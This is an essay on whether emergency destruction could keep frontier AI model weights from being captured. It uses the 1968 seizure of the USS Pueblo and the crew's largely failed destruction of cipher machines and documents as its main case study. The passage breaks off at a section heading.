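# Can Emergency Destruction Keep AI Model Weights from Being Captured? The Evidence of the USS Pueblo

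## What would it mean to destroy model weights on capture?

Emergency destruction means making sensitive material useless in the short time before an adversary gets hold of it. Navies and embassies have long planned for it, mostly for codebooks and cipher machines. Frontier AI models, those at or near the highest capability of their day, raise the same problem. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it can do, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. An owner facing either of the last two might want to destroy the weights before the attackers reached them, but whether that could work is an open question.

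The test case is the USS Pueblo, an American signals-intelligence ship. North Korean forces fired on, boarded and seized it on 23 January 1968, apparently in international waters. The crew tried to destroy the secret material aboard but largely failed. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the North Koreans got a dozen encryption machines, the manuals for maintaining them and other code material.

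### Why the file is enough

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Roughly speaking, a language model's software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. It passes those lists through many layers of arithmetic, most of it multiplication by large tables of weights. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training is a long search for weights that make the predictions good. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the model's abilities are encoded in their values.

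Someone who has the weights needs little else to run the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists everything required: the weights, the tokenizer (the rules for cutting up text), a description of the architecture (the arrangement of the layers) and enough code to run the model on any input. All of these except the weights are small. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many employees need to know it and one of them could leave with it memorized. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

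Training a model also costs far more than running a stolen copy. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to run a model over a thousand tokens. At those prices, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.

Open-weight models, whose developers put the weights online for anyone to download, show the same thing in practice. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way. The software developer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported that seven providers were already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A thief would find it somewhat harder to run a stolen model, because Moonshot wanted other companies to run Kimi K3 and told them which software to use. People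 who stole a closed model would also have to steal or write the serving code, which would delay them but not prevent them from using the model.

An adversary would also need hardware far more powerful than a laptop to run the model. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a commercially available Dell server with NVIDIA's B300 chips as compatible. An adversary who seizes a data centre gets suitable machines along with the weights, provided the machines still work and have power.

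A developer whose weights are captured also loses control over what the model does. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on defending AI labs against top-priority state attacks, pointed out that thieves can strip out the safety training a developer added before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same weakness in open-weight models and adds that nobody can recall weights once they are released, because anyone who kept a copy still has it even if a hosting site takes the file down. So an owner who means to destroy the weights has to do it before a thief has a copy.

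### A 2-terabyte example

Developers of closed frontier models seldom publish their size, so a round figure has to serve. Take a model with one trillion parameters, and let each occupy two bytes, a common format:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

Public figures roughly agree with this. In 2024, RAND assumed that frontier weights took up terabytes and expected them to grow. Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi K2 has one trillion parameters, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured its repository at 958.52 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its download is only 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot trained it to work with four-bit weights. At half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 1.4 terabytes.

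So the parameter count does not determine the file size. Two terabytes could hold the example's trillion-parameter model, or one of about 3.6 trillion parameters stored as compactly as K3. The owner of the example model may therefore also keep a compact version for everyday service, perhaps a quarter of the size, which might be nearly as useful to a captor.

RAND says the large size of frontier weights helps defenders, because transferring terabytes is easier to notice or block than transferring a few pages. This holds for theft over a network, but 2 terabytes of weights fit on one ordinary solid-state drive small enough for a shirt pocket.

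### Where the copies lie

If the weights existed only on that one drive, someone could destroy them with a hammer. But a model in use exists in many copies, and the machines that hold them may belong to people other than its developer.

- Storage: the finished weights sit on storage servers in a data centre, and other machines load them from there.
- Accelerator memory: the chips that do the arithmetic must hold the weights in their own memory while the model runs. One chip has room for a few hundred gigabytes at most, so the example model spreads over a group of chips. A popular service runs many such groups, each with a full set.
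- Checkpoints: training software saves its state at intervals so that a crash does not waste the whole run. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, list these saved states among the sensitive assets of training, since each can represent months of computing. A late checkpoint is nearly as good as the finished model. It is often several times larger as well, because it includes the training algorithm's working values.
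- Backups: prudent owners keep spare copies against fire and failure, preferably at another site. RAND includes backup tools in even its most basic set of security measures.
- Other data centres: a service with users around the world runs in many places. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising weights in accelerator memory, describes models running on rented chips and in shared, widely scattered data centres, with the same weights in place through millions of requests. Some customers run a model on their own premises.
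- Fine-tuned versions: developers train a finished model further for a particular task or customer. A full-size variant keeps nearly all the abilities of the original, so for a captor it is the original.

There may also be stray copies. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers at AI labs sometimes still had weights on their laptops, though she expected the practice to shrink. RAND's list of 38 attack routes includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, and RAND proposes gathering all copies onto a few closely watched systems. This would also make emergency destruction easier, because there would be fewer places to reach in a hurry. But it conflicts with keeping backups, which an owner needs to avoid losing the model when the main copy is destroyed, and a backup in another country is one more building to defend.

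Training data, the text, code, images and other material used to produce the weights, are a separate asset that the model does not need to run. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, developers of open-weight models usually release the weights without the datasets or the training code, and the models still work. Destroying the data would therefore not disable captured weights. Destroying only the weights would leave a captor with data for training a new model, though that would still require computing power and skill. Owners also have less control over data than over weights because, as RAND observes, much of it comes from public sources or commercial sellers.

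### Capture and exfiltration

An asset can be lost through capture or exfiltration. Capture means that an adversary gains physical possession of the site or hardware that holds it. Exfiltration means copying data out of a system without permission, which leaves the original in place. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes the typical case of weight exfiltration, in which an attacker compromises the data centre that hosts the weights and smuggles them out over the network.

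Emergency destruction may work when hardware is captured, but not after weights have been exfiltrated. Captured hardware holds the copy that the owner wants to destroy, and a device inside it may still be able to do so. After exfiltration, the owner can erase only the copy that stayed behind, and so loses the model while the thief keeps it. Destroying the weights while they are still being copied would stop the transfer, but so would unplugging the network cable, which would leave the owner's copy intact.

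Real attacks can combine capture and exfiltration. An insider who steals a drive has captured it, but if they copy the file to a new drive instead, they have exfiltrated the file and nothing is missing from the original drive. Raiders might hold a building just long enough to copy the weights and leave. The owner would then have to destroy the weights before the copying ends, which could be well before the raiders leave.

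Most thinking about weight security concerns exfiltration. RAND says that most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country trying to take the weights by stealth. The California Legislature likewise included exfiltration of a frontier model's weights in its definition of a critical safety incident (though only where death or bodily injury results) and did not mention seizure of the machines. This emphasis is reasonable if stealthy theft is the likelier danger, but it means that seizure, where destruction would be most useful, has received the least attention.

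The technical word for such destruction is zeroisation, which means erasing keys or other secrets from a device so that nobody can recover them. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* gives two official American definitions, one covering stored data of any sort and the other covering only the removal of a key from cipher equipment. By either definition, zeroisation goes further than ordinary deletion, which commonly removes a file's entry in an index but leaves the contents on the disk. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a secret as destroyed only if no information about its value can be recovered. The keys-only definition matters for weights because a modern encryption key takes up just 32 bytes, about one sixty-billionth the size of the example model. If the stored weights are encrypted, erasing every copy of the key makes them unreadable. This method is called cryptographic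 erasure.

### Five conditions

Destruction on capture protects the weights only if all of the following hold.

1. Someone, or some sensor, notices the threat.
2. A person or a machine decides to destroy.
3. The means of destruction work.
4. They finish in time.
5. No usable copy remains elsewhere in the adversary's hands.

All five conditions have to hold, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding once those before it have held. The chance that all five hold is then 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. The overall chance also can't be higher than the chance of the weakest condition holding. If the owner has only an even chance of noticing the attack, a device that erases everything instantly cannot raise the overall chance above 50 per cent. Engineers can do most about the third and fourth conditions, so it would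 be easy to put all the effort there and neglect the others.

Noticing, deciding and erasing also draw on a single allowance of time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to erase < time until the adversary has the weights in usable form

Suppose a data centre's doors and guards can hold off an assault for ten minutes. If staff need four minutes to confirm that the assault is real, and five more to reach someone with the authority to destroy a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars, they have one minute left to erase the weights. A faster erasure method would help, and deciding beforehand who may give the order could free several more minutes.

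A destruction method has to work even if the equipment has lost power or network access during the attack, and it has to destroy every copy of the weights in the building, including those in the memory of running chips. It fails if it destroys the storage servers but misses one group of accelerators.

The last condition covers only the adversary's copies, so the owner can keep a backup safely out of reach, which makes the decision to destroy much easier. An encrypted file without its key doesn't count as "usable", because the adversary can't run it. But this is the one condition that can fail long before the emergency starts. If an intruder quietly copied the weights in March, destroying them during an assault in June won't keep them from the adversary, and the owner may not know about the earlier theft. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

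According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND, which counts leaks as well as thefts, had already found one case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time got out permanently. The news reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Once those files were circulating, nothing either company did to its own machines could have brought them back.

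## What did the Pueblo's captain ask for, and why was he refused?

Two of the five conditions, that the means of destruction work and that they finish in time, depend largely on what an owner installs beforehand. Commander Lloyd Bucher, the Pueblo's captain, knew his ship fell short on both and asked for help before it sailed. The Navy mostly refused because of the cost. Officials all the way up to a White House committee believed that no country would seize an American naval ship in international waters, and that belief underlay the refusal.

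### A cheap conversion

The Pueblo began as an Army cargo ship, launched in 1944 and taken out of service ten years later. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Pueblo III (AGER-2)*, the Navy took it over in April 1966 to make it one of a new class of small ships that would intercept signals off hostile coasts. The Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which directed American signals intelligence and produced the government's ciphers, had asked for 12 to 15 of these ships, but the Defense Department's budget allowed three.

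In *The Seizure of USS Pueblo (AGER-2)*, Cox (2018), then director of the Navy's history office, describes the programme as hastily planned and done on the cheap. Time's *The Pueblo*, a 1969 report on Bucher's testimony, says the refit was originally allocated $5.5 million, which was later cut by $1 million. This produced a top-heavy ship with unreliable engines and even less reliable steering. Walker, writing for the Warfare History Network, counts 180 steering failures in three days of trials off San Diego. The steering failed again as the ship reached Yokosuka in Japan on 1 December 1967, and a tug had to bring it in. So few people in the fleet knew what the ship was for that it kept receiving stores meant for a small freighter.

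Cox writes that Bucher tried to have most of the defects fixed before the first mission, but the Navy turned down necessary repairs for lack of money. So his requests for means of destruction competed for money with a long list of repairs, on a ship the Navy had chosen because it was cheap.

### What Bucher asked for

Bucher mainly asked for a system that could destroy the secret equipment quickly. Time reported that he tried repeatedly to get one, and that the Navy refused and issued fire axes and sledgehammers instead. A U.S. Naval Institute article defending his decision to surrender says the Navy rejected his written request as too expensive. Neither account dates that request or names the office that answered it. But Time describes the requests as part of the refit, and the ship left the shipyard in September 1967, so any refusal during the refit came at least three months before anyone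 assessed the risk of a voyage to North Korea.

The Pueblo was in Japan from 1 December 1967 to 11 January 1968. During that time, according to Walker, Bucher asked his superior, Rear Admiral Frank Johnson, for TNT charges to sink the ship in an emergency. Johnson's command instead offered thermite, a powder mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel. Bucher declined it as extremely hazardous and against naval regulations. He later wrote that he let the matter drop because he didn't want his superiors to think he was obsessed with blowing up his own ship. According to the Naval Institute, he also looked for dynamite before leaving Japan but found none.

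The Navy would not pay for an incinerator either, so Bucher bought one with $1,300 from the crew's recreation fund. It is unclear whether this was the fuel-fed type he had first wanted or a cheaper substitute. The Naval Institute calls it a commercial fuel-fed incinerator, Time described it only as small, and Cox does not give the type. All three agree that it was poorly suited to the amount of paper aboard. When he bought it, Bucher had no way of knowing how much material he might have to order destroyed, because he lacked the clearance to enter the "research" compartment, where the intelligence staff kept most of their secrets.

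The ship would have needed this equipment less if it had carried fewer secret publications. Cox writes that the crew could not offload the excess in the rush to begin the mission, and he does not mention anyone refusing permission. The ship had orders to offload its excess cipher material. NSA (1969) listed what it should have kept: ten cipher machines, repair kits, seven maintenance manuals, three sets of operating instructions, eleven general documents, and keying material (the secret settings for the machines) for January to March 1968. When officials heard of the capture, they presumed that the rest was safely ashore, and only later learned that it was not.

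### Why the risk looked small

On 16 December 1967 Admiral Johnson proposed the Pueblo's first mission, a patrol off North Korea. He rated the risk as minimal because the ship would stay in international waters. He made this assessment at about the time the ship's captain was asking him for TNT.

Some evidence supported the rating. The Pueblo's sister ship, the USS Banner, had completed 16 patrols by the end of 1967, and although Soviet and Chinese vessels harassed it at times, the incidents did not escalate. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency noted that North Korean jets had intercepted American aircraft, but that North Korea had never intercepted an American naval vessel. They expected it to follow the Soviet and Chinese example. Cox notes that nobody had forcibly boarded an American naval ship in peacetime since 1807. In his account, the Pueblo relied mainly on law and naval custom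 for protection, not on its two machine guns. Admiral Johnson wanted the guns covered or stowed so that they would not provoke anyone. The Air Force offered to keep planes ready for a rescue, but the Navy declined.

This reasoning assumed that North Korea would act like the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had a reason to leave American spy ships alone because it had its own off American coasts. North Korea had no such fleet to protect, and its guns had sunk a South Korean naval vessel in January 1967. The rating also measured only the chance of an attack and ignored how much the ship would lose in one, which was the better argument for spending money on destruction.

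Every higher level of command accepted the low risk rating, up to the 303 Committee, the White House body that controlled spy programmes. In *USS Pueblo*, a collection of declassified documents, Prados and Cheevers (2014) explain that President Lyndon Johnson's policy was to approve only missions of minimum risk. They think the ship probably would not have sailed with a higher rating. So an officer who wanted the mission to go ahead had to call it safe, which left him little ground for requesting expensive precautions. Walker writes that Bucher asked to have the mission reclassified as hazardous and that his superiors refused this too.

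NSA's attitude to captured equipment may also have weakened the case for spending. Its director, General Marshall Carter, told Congress in 1969 that the agency designed cipher machines on the assumption that an enemy would get hold of some. Security depended on the keys, which changed at least once a day. On this view, losing a machine was regrettable but tolerable. That reasoning didn't apply to the intelligence reports aboard, and it doesn't apply to model weights either, because an owner can't make a captured set worthless by issuing new ones the next day.

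### The message that stopped being a warning

In late December 1967 a junior NSA analyst drafted a strongly worded message recommending that the Navy cancel the patrol. *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo* (Mobley 2015), an article in the CIA's journal, reports that NSA's managers softened the draft at each stage of review because they did not want to interfere in an operation that the Navy controlled. They labelled it as information, added a sentence saying that it was not meant to reflect adversely on the Navy's proposal, and shortened the list of recipients. The version sent on 29 December described North Korea's sensitivity to ships and aircraft off its coast but did not use the word "warning". According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, it also included a statement that the risk was minimal, in nearly the same words as Admiral Johnson's proposal.

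The message went to the reconnaissance centre of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Staff there forwarded it to the Pacific command in Hawaii, where it also went no higher than the staff. NSA's *Post Incident Reviews and Damage Assessment*, a declassified chapter of the agency's history of the affair, quotes Otis Pike, the congressman who led the House inquiry, as saying that no member of the Joint Chiefs ever received it. The Joint Chiefs approved the mission on 2 January 1968, four days after NSA sent the message.

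Mobley believes that the same information, presented differently, would probably have stopped the mission or at least made the military reconsider the rating. The commander of the Pacific Fleet, who did not see the message until after the capture, said it would have made no difference. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but two other episodes support him. Early in 1967 NSA had sent a similar advisory about the Banner to many Navy commands. The Navy sent the ship anyway and North Korea did not react, which can only have made the next advisory seem less urgent. Lieutenant Commander MacKinnon, who was on the Pacific Fleet's staff, studied the plans for the Pueblo and concluded that the mission should not go ahead. The U.S. Naval Institute (1989) reports that he told three superiors in turn, the last of them either the fleet's commander or his chief of staff, and that all three rebuffed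 him. A blunter message from NSA might also have failed to stop the mission.

### Would the missing equipment have helped?

A rapid destruction system probably would have helped, at least with the machines. Bucher ordered emergency destruction when the North Koreans opened fire, before they boarded. The crew had recognized the threat and decided to act, though late, but their tools were inadequate. Cox writes that sledgehammers broke on the equipment and axes worked only somewhat better. A system that could destroy the machines in a few minutes would have had enough time. Its benefit would have been limited, though, because the system Time described was for electronics, and much of what the ship lost was on paper.

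Thermite, which can melt through metal casings, could probably have done some of the same work, but Bucher had turned it down, so the Navy was not solely to blame. His reasons were good in peacetime. A crew has to live beside its destruction equipment for months, through storms and engine trouble, and a thermite accident could have burned the ship even with no enemy nearby.

The lack of scuttling charges probably mattered less. Without them, sinking the ship would have taken about two hours and cut the power, including to the radios. Bucher had just over two hours between the first North Korean approach and the boarding, so he would have had to start almost at once, when only one patrol vessel was in sight and no shot had been fired. He also feared that the ship would be without power if American jets came to the rescue. TNT would have sunk the ship quickly, but the water was shallow enough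 for divers to salvage secret material from the wreck, so sinking it would only have delayed the North Koreans. Few of the crew could have survived for long in the near-freezing water.

A better incinerator in the same place would have helped little. The one Bucher bought was exposed to gunfire and burned bulky publications slowly, and a larger model would have fixed only the slowness. The crew burned papers in passageways and in the unventilated research space instead. A protected, ventilated incinerator inside the ship might have helped considerably, but installing one would have meant rebuilding part of an already top-heavy vessel.

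Putting the surplus paper ashore would have taken almost no money or effort, and it would have worked under any conditions, because documents in a safe in Japan need no fuel, power or order from the captain to stay secure. The Naval Institute counts 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment aboard, of which NSA judged that up to 80 per cent had been compromised. Offloading in port could not have removed the intelligence messages, as many as 8,000, that the ship received by radio during the voyage. Still, the failure to offload probably did as much harm as any refusal except that of the destruction system. After the capture, a group under the United States Intelligence Board, which coordinated the intelligence agencies, concluded that the existing rules for exposed posts were adequate but that people had not strictly followed them. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be keeping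 spare checkpoints and fine-tuned versions off a site that does not need them. This requires no new technology and would take far less of the security budget than a destruction system.

### How the inquiries assigned blame

Within two weeks of the capture, President Johnson had a committee investigating it under George Ball, a former under-secretary of state. The committee's staff added questions to the president's own, and the first was why the Pueblo had no automatic destruction equipment, according to the State Department's *Report Prepared by the Ball Committee*. The committee's draft criticised the mission's planning so bluntly that Defense Secretary Clark Clifford ordered the report destroyed, according to Prados and Cheevers, who found a surviving draft in the president's papers.

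The Navy's court of inquiry, a panel of five admirals, sat from January to March 1969, after North Korea had released the crew. It recommended that Bucher face a court-martial, chiefly for letting the North Koreans take his ship while he still had the power to resist. Two of the other charges were that he had failed to complete emergency destruction and that he had not organised and trained his crew for it before sailing. The first was harsh, because the Navy had refused his requests for better tools. The second was fairer, because drills required few resources, although heavy seas and ice had kept most of the crew sick or busy for much of the voyage. The court also recommended a court-martial for Lieutenant Stephen Harris, who led the intelligence detachment, in part because he had not told Bucher about the detachment's deficiencies.

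Higher up, the court recommended letters of reprimand for Admiral Johnson and Captain Everett Gladding. Gladding was the Naval Security Group officer responsible for the detachment's readiness and one of the three superiors who had rebuffed MacKinnon. According to a May 1969 newspaper report, Papers Past's *Bucher Trial Quashed*, one finding against Johnson was that he negligently failed to verify the procedures for destroying classified documents. That finding came closest to addressing the refused requests. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the affair lists five officers whom the court wanted to punish. All of them served on the ship or in the Pacific commands above it, and none faced a charge over the refit budget.

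The Pacific Fleet's commander and the Chief of Naval Operations reduced the proposed courts-martial to letters of reprimand. On 6 May 1969 the Secretary of the Navy, John Chafee, dropped the matter. He said the crew had suffered enough in captivity, and that the charge of failing to foresee the emergency could apply in some degree to many of their superiors. He said the main cause was the "sudden collapse of a premise which had been assumed at every level", namely that a naval ship on the high seas was safe from seizure. In February, NSA's counsel had similarly advised the Navy not to admit that anyone was at fault and to say that it had made logical assumptions from long experience of international law. Chafee's explanation is a fair account of what people believed, but it leaves out that MacKinnon and the NSA analyst had questioned the premise before the ship sailed, and that Bucher had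 asked for a way to limit the damage if it proved wrong.

Congress blamed the system. In April 1969 the House passed a resolution against sending manned ships or planes into danger areas to gather intelligence without adequate protection from attack or capture. The resolution did not mention the means of destroying secrets if that protection failed. Pike's subcommittee concluded in its July report that the military command had grown too large and had too many layers to respond to an emergency. It also found that officials in Washington had neither delegated authority nor given clear guidance on what to do during one. The subcommittee said its inquiry had been too narrow for it to propose a solution.

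## What did the crew manage to destroy, and what did the loss cost?

The crew destroyed little. NSA estimated that North Korea got between 50 and 80 per cent of the classified documents aboard, and that only about 5 per cent of the interception equipment was beyond repair or use. The lack of a rapid destruction system explains part of this. A late start and a store of papers that should not have been on the ship explain much of the rest. The United States repaired some of the damage within weeks by issuing new keys, but it could not undo what the captured reports revealed. The loss of the cipher machines was also more serious than NSA believed, because of a spy who had not yet been caught.

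### From first contact to boarding

The U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association's *USS Pueblo Assault* describes the first contact, and Unredacted's *The USS Pueblo* (2013) gives the times of several of the ship's radio messages. Together with Cox's account of the boarding, they produce this sequence for 23 January 1968, in local time:

- Shortly before 12:00: a North Korean submarine chaser approaches the Pueblo, 15.8 miles from the nearest land, and challenges its nationality.
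- About 12:30: three torpedo boats and two MiG fighters arrive.
- 13:28: the crew radios that the North Koreans intend to open fire.
- 14:10: the crew asks for "some help".
- 14:25: the crew reports an order to stop, and adds that destruction is incomplete and some publications will be compromised.
- About 14:30: a torpedo boat closes in with ten armed men, and Bucher decides not to resist.

NSA reconstructed the crew's actions during this time by interviewing them after their release eleven months later. According to NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo*, the crew was ordered to prepare for emergency destruction fairly early but didn't start destroying material until the North Koreans opened fire. The men in the research space then started five or six minutes before the bridge told them to.

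NSA estimated that the crew spent 20 to 40 minutes on the documents. Its more detailed study of the cipher losses, *Cryptographic Damage Assessment, USS Pueblo, AGER-2*, estimated that they spent 30 to 45 minutes on the machines and 15 to 20 at the safe that held most of the keying material.

These estimates do not fit together well. In the account of the safe, work began 10 to 15 minutes after the order to destroy, lasted 15 to 20 minutes, and stopped about 30 minutes before the boarding. That totals roughly an hour, which would put the first shots at about 13:30, just after the crew radioed that shots were coming. The estimate for documents would put the start of the work at 13:50 or later. The men had been under fire and then spent eleven months in prison, so their timings are unlikely to be exact. On either estimate, about an hour and a half of the two and a half hours, and perhaps more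 than two hours, passed before anyone destroyed anything.

The crew had noticed the threat by noon, so most of the delay came from deciding whether to start destruction. Bucher probably had several reasons for waiting. His orders were to avoid provoking the North Koreans, and harassment was a normal part of the job. Two North Korean trawlers had circled the ship the day before and then left. If the submarine chaser had also left, destroying the equipment early would have ended the mission for nothing.

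Bucher also put off calling general quarters, the alarm that sends a crew to battle stations, for fear of provoking the first ship. Cox points out that the emergency destruction plan was written for a crew already at general quarters. When the order to destroy came, the men with assigned tasks were in the wrong places.

Bucher tried to win back some time once the shooting had started. *Pueblo Scapegoat*, a U.S. Naval Institute article by the historian Jack Cheevers, describes him following the North Koreans towards port at four knots and then stopping so that his men could destroy more. The gunboats opened fire again. This was probably the fire that mortally wounded a sailor, Duane Hodges, and injured others as they destroyed papers near the safe. If so, Bucher's attempt to gain time ended the destruction of papers there.

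### Hammers against circuit boards

The Pueblo carried ten cipher machines of four types, and NSA recorded what the crew did to each. They were most successful with the only KL-47, which enciphered messages with wired wheels called rotors. They smashed its keyboard and printing unit with a sledgehammer and a fire axe, and broke up four sets of rotors so thoroughly that reconstructing a working set would have been very difficult. This took 15 to 20 minutes, at least a third of the time available for all ten machines.

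How badly the crew damaged each of the two KW-7s, which enciphered teletype messages, depended largely on when they reached it. They opened the first, pulled out most of its circuit boards, knocked the components off them and battered the case. They left two boards inside, which held the logic that combined the keys. They reached the second KW-7 last, after the North Koreans had boarded. By then they could not find a sledgehammer, an axe or a chipping hammer, so they threw its boards against the wall. One crewman thought this machine could work again with a new plugboard.

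The crew was short of space as well as time. The men piled up the secret boards from the three KWR-37s, which received the Navy's intelligence broadcasts, but the crypto room was too crowded for anyone to swing a sledgehammer properly. They used a chipping hammer to knock off the components, leaving the boards largely unbroken. They treated the boards of the four KG-14s in much the same way. A crewman believed that two of the KG-14s reached the North Koreans in very good condition.

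Nobody destroyed the spare parts. The kits for the KWR-37 and KG-14 were under the desk where an operator was keeping up the radio link with Japan, and reaching them would have disrupted the ship's best link to the outside world. The seven maintenance manuals were on a shelf in the research space because they did not fit in the crypto room. Three men tore up about half of them and burned none. NSA assumed that the North Koreans had pieced the torn manuals together, and concluded that they could very probably assemble at least one working KW-7, KWR-37 and KG-14 from the boards and spares.

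The estimate of 5 per cent comes from NSA's discussion of the other electronics, the equipment for intercepting signals. Eleven men worked in the research spaces at various times, and they did not have enough axes and hammers. They began by smashing the front panels, which jammed the units in their racks. When they realised that the insides were almost unharmed, they tried to pull the units out and could not. NSA judged that destroying all of this equipment would still have achieved little, because the North Koreans also had the spare parts and manuals, and the crew later told their interrogators which signals each position was used to listen for.

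Cheevers describes a later test of these methods in *Act of War*, a history of the affair excerpted on the website Station HYPO. NSA investigators attacked similar cipher machines with sledgehammers and fire axes, striking as hard and as often as the crew said they had. The metal cases were remarkably strong, and pounding did little damage to the circuit boards. Some smashed components could be put back together in as little as 30 minutes. Cheevers gives no results for individual models, and the investigators had to rely on the crew's memory of how hard they had struck. Still, the test makes it hard to blame the result on a lack of effort. NSA analysts called the crew's work on the cipher machines "very concentrated and noteworthy" for the time and tools they had.

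### One bag overboard

The sheer amount of paper made it hard to destroy, though it should have been easier to destroy than metal. NSA found that the crew had not always kept it in safes, because the rooms counted as secure. The men lit fires in two or three waste bins outside the research space. They also packed papers into weighted bags to throw into the sea, and used laundry bags and mattress covers when those ran out, but only one bag went overboard.

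According to Cheevers, the crew planned to throw the bags overboard once the ship reached water 100 fathoms (about 180 metres) deep, but it never did. Regulations forbade dumping secret papers in shallow water, where an enemy could recover them, and Cheevers adds that the North Koreans did recover the one bag that went overboard. Cox writes that little went into the sea also because men who tried to throw things out of the portholes drew fire at once.

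Other papers were left torn on the deck, and NSA's estimate has a wide range because nobody could say how many of them the North Koreans had reassembled. The only cipher documents that NSA could confirm were destroyed were three January code documents from the radio room, which the crew had tied to a toolbox and thrown overboard. Even these may not have been lost to the North Koreans, because the CIA reported in August 1968 that their divers had recovered the equipment that the crew threw into the sea.

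The keying material was the most important thing to destroy first, but the emergency plan assigned no one to the safe that held it. The safe's custodian was elsewhere when the order came and stayed there for about ten minutes. By the time he arrived, smoke had driven other men out of the unventilated operating spaces, and they had moved their burning bins to the open deck a few feet from the safe. The men could breathe there but were exposed to the guns. Sailors stationed nearby came to help.

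The burning at the safe lasted about ten minutes. It stopped when North Korean fire hit Hodges and the others, and it never properly resumed, although another half hour passed before the boarding. Two bags of material from the safe stayed on the deck. NSA estimated that the men had worked effectively on the documents there for 10 to 15 minutes.

Most of the helpers had no clearance for the research spaces, and none of them could tell one cipher document from another. They reported destroying items such as "quite a few pubs" and two long grey paperbacks. NSA could identify from such descriptions that two of the 36 books of key cards had been destroyed, and probably part of a third. It thought that between four and eight of the 13 one-time pads had been destroyed, but could give no number for the 22 key lists. The custodian said he had burned every key list, but others described destroying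 what sounded like key lists some time later.

NSA therefore had to presume that the North Koreans had all the keying material, so keys that the crew had burned without keeping a record caused as much trouble as keys they had lost. A model's owner would be in a similar position after an attack if some copies of the weights had been erased and nobody knew which.

### Papers that should already have been ash

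Much of what the men were trying to burn was out of date. Navy rules required a ship to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month. The Pueblo was still carrying its November keys, due for destruction by 15 December, while the ship was in Japan, and its December keys, due by 15 January, eight days before the capture.

The Navy normally sent each ship a list authorising it to destroy its old keys. The immediate reason the Pueblo still had its old keys was that the Post Office had returned its list undelivered. But the rules required a custodian who received no list to destroy the keys anyway and report having done so. Officials in Washington assumed that an experienced custodian would have followed this rule, and nobody checked.

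The ship carried a large surplus of key cards, machines and documents. It was supposed to have six books of key cards, but NSA counted 36. Admiral Johnson's command had also told it to keep its four KG-14s, even though their keys and operating instructions had gone ashore and the crew could not use them. In the emergency, the men spent time breaking up these four machines. The surplus documents came from many offices, each of which had supplied what it thought the mission needed, and some were in multiple copies.

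The old keys were also the only thing the crew could have safely destroyed at noon without being sure of North Korea's intentions. Wrecking a working cipher machine on a false alarm would have cut the ship off from its headquarters. Burning the November keys would have done no harm, since they were already more than a month overdue for destruction.

NSA thought that a drilled crew carrying only authorised material would have kept the damage to American ciphers negligible. This is plausible, since men who went straight to the safe when the firing began could have had up to an hour to destroy a sixth as many books of key cards. But that would have taken some organisation, and there was hardly any on the day. Lieutenant Harris, who led the intelligence detachment, told his debriefers that he "didn't pay any attention to the emergency destruction" because he was overseeing the messages to Japan.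 According to Cheevers, the ship's two slow shredders went unused. Bucher heard that the work was going well, but there was no secure line between the bridge and the research space, and he did not really know how much remained.

### What new keys could repair

The United States could make the current and future keys worthless to anyone who held them. NSA's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo* explains how the keys worked. A key list contained the instructions for setting up the machine for no more than 24 hours. A key card was a punched card that went into a holder in the machine. Pins made contact through the holes, and the pattern of contacts in effect rewired the machine. Someone who had the machine but used the wrong card would get nothing readable.

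On 24 January, the day after the capture, every user of the main systems was ordered to stop using the keys that the Pueblo had carried. New keys replaced those for later months before anyone had used the old ones to send a message. A few minor tactical codes took longer to replace, and users had orders to rely on them as little as possible in the meantime. The replacement was complete by 1 March 1968, just over five weeks after the capture.

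NSA had planned for the capture of machines, and its analysts judged that losing them posed a minimal threat to American communications. Louis Tordella, the agency's deputy director, put the threat to future messages sent on these systems at zero in NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (July 1969).

Replacing a key protects only later messages. Anyone who had recorded American messages enciphered with the old keys in November and December 1967 could now match each day's recordings to that day's key and read them, whichever ship or station had sent them. NSA doubted that North Korea had recorded enough traffic to benefit, but it believed that the Soviet Union had.

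The United States could have learned what it had lost by reviewing those two months of messages, but nobody did so in 1968 because officials did not know the old keys had been aboard until the crew came home. By then, according to Tordella's report, much of the broadcast material from those months had been destroyed, and NSA could not assess the damage.

The January keys exposed the messages sent from 1 to 24 January, but they mattered less because the ship already held many of those messages in plain language.

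### What nobody could replace

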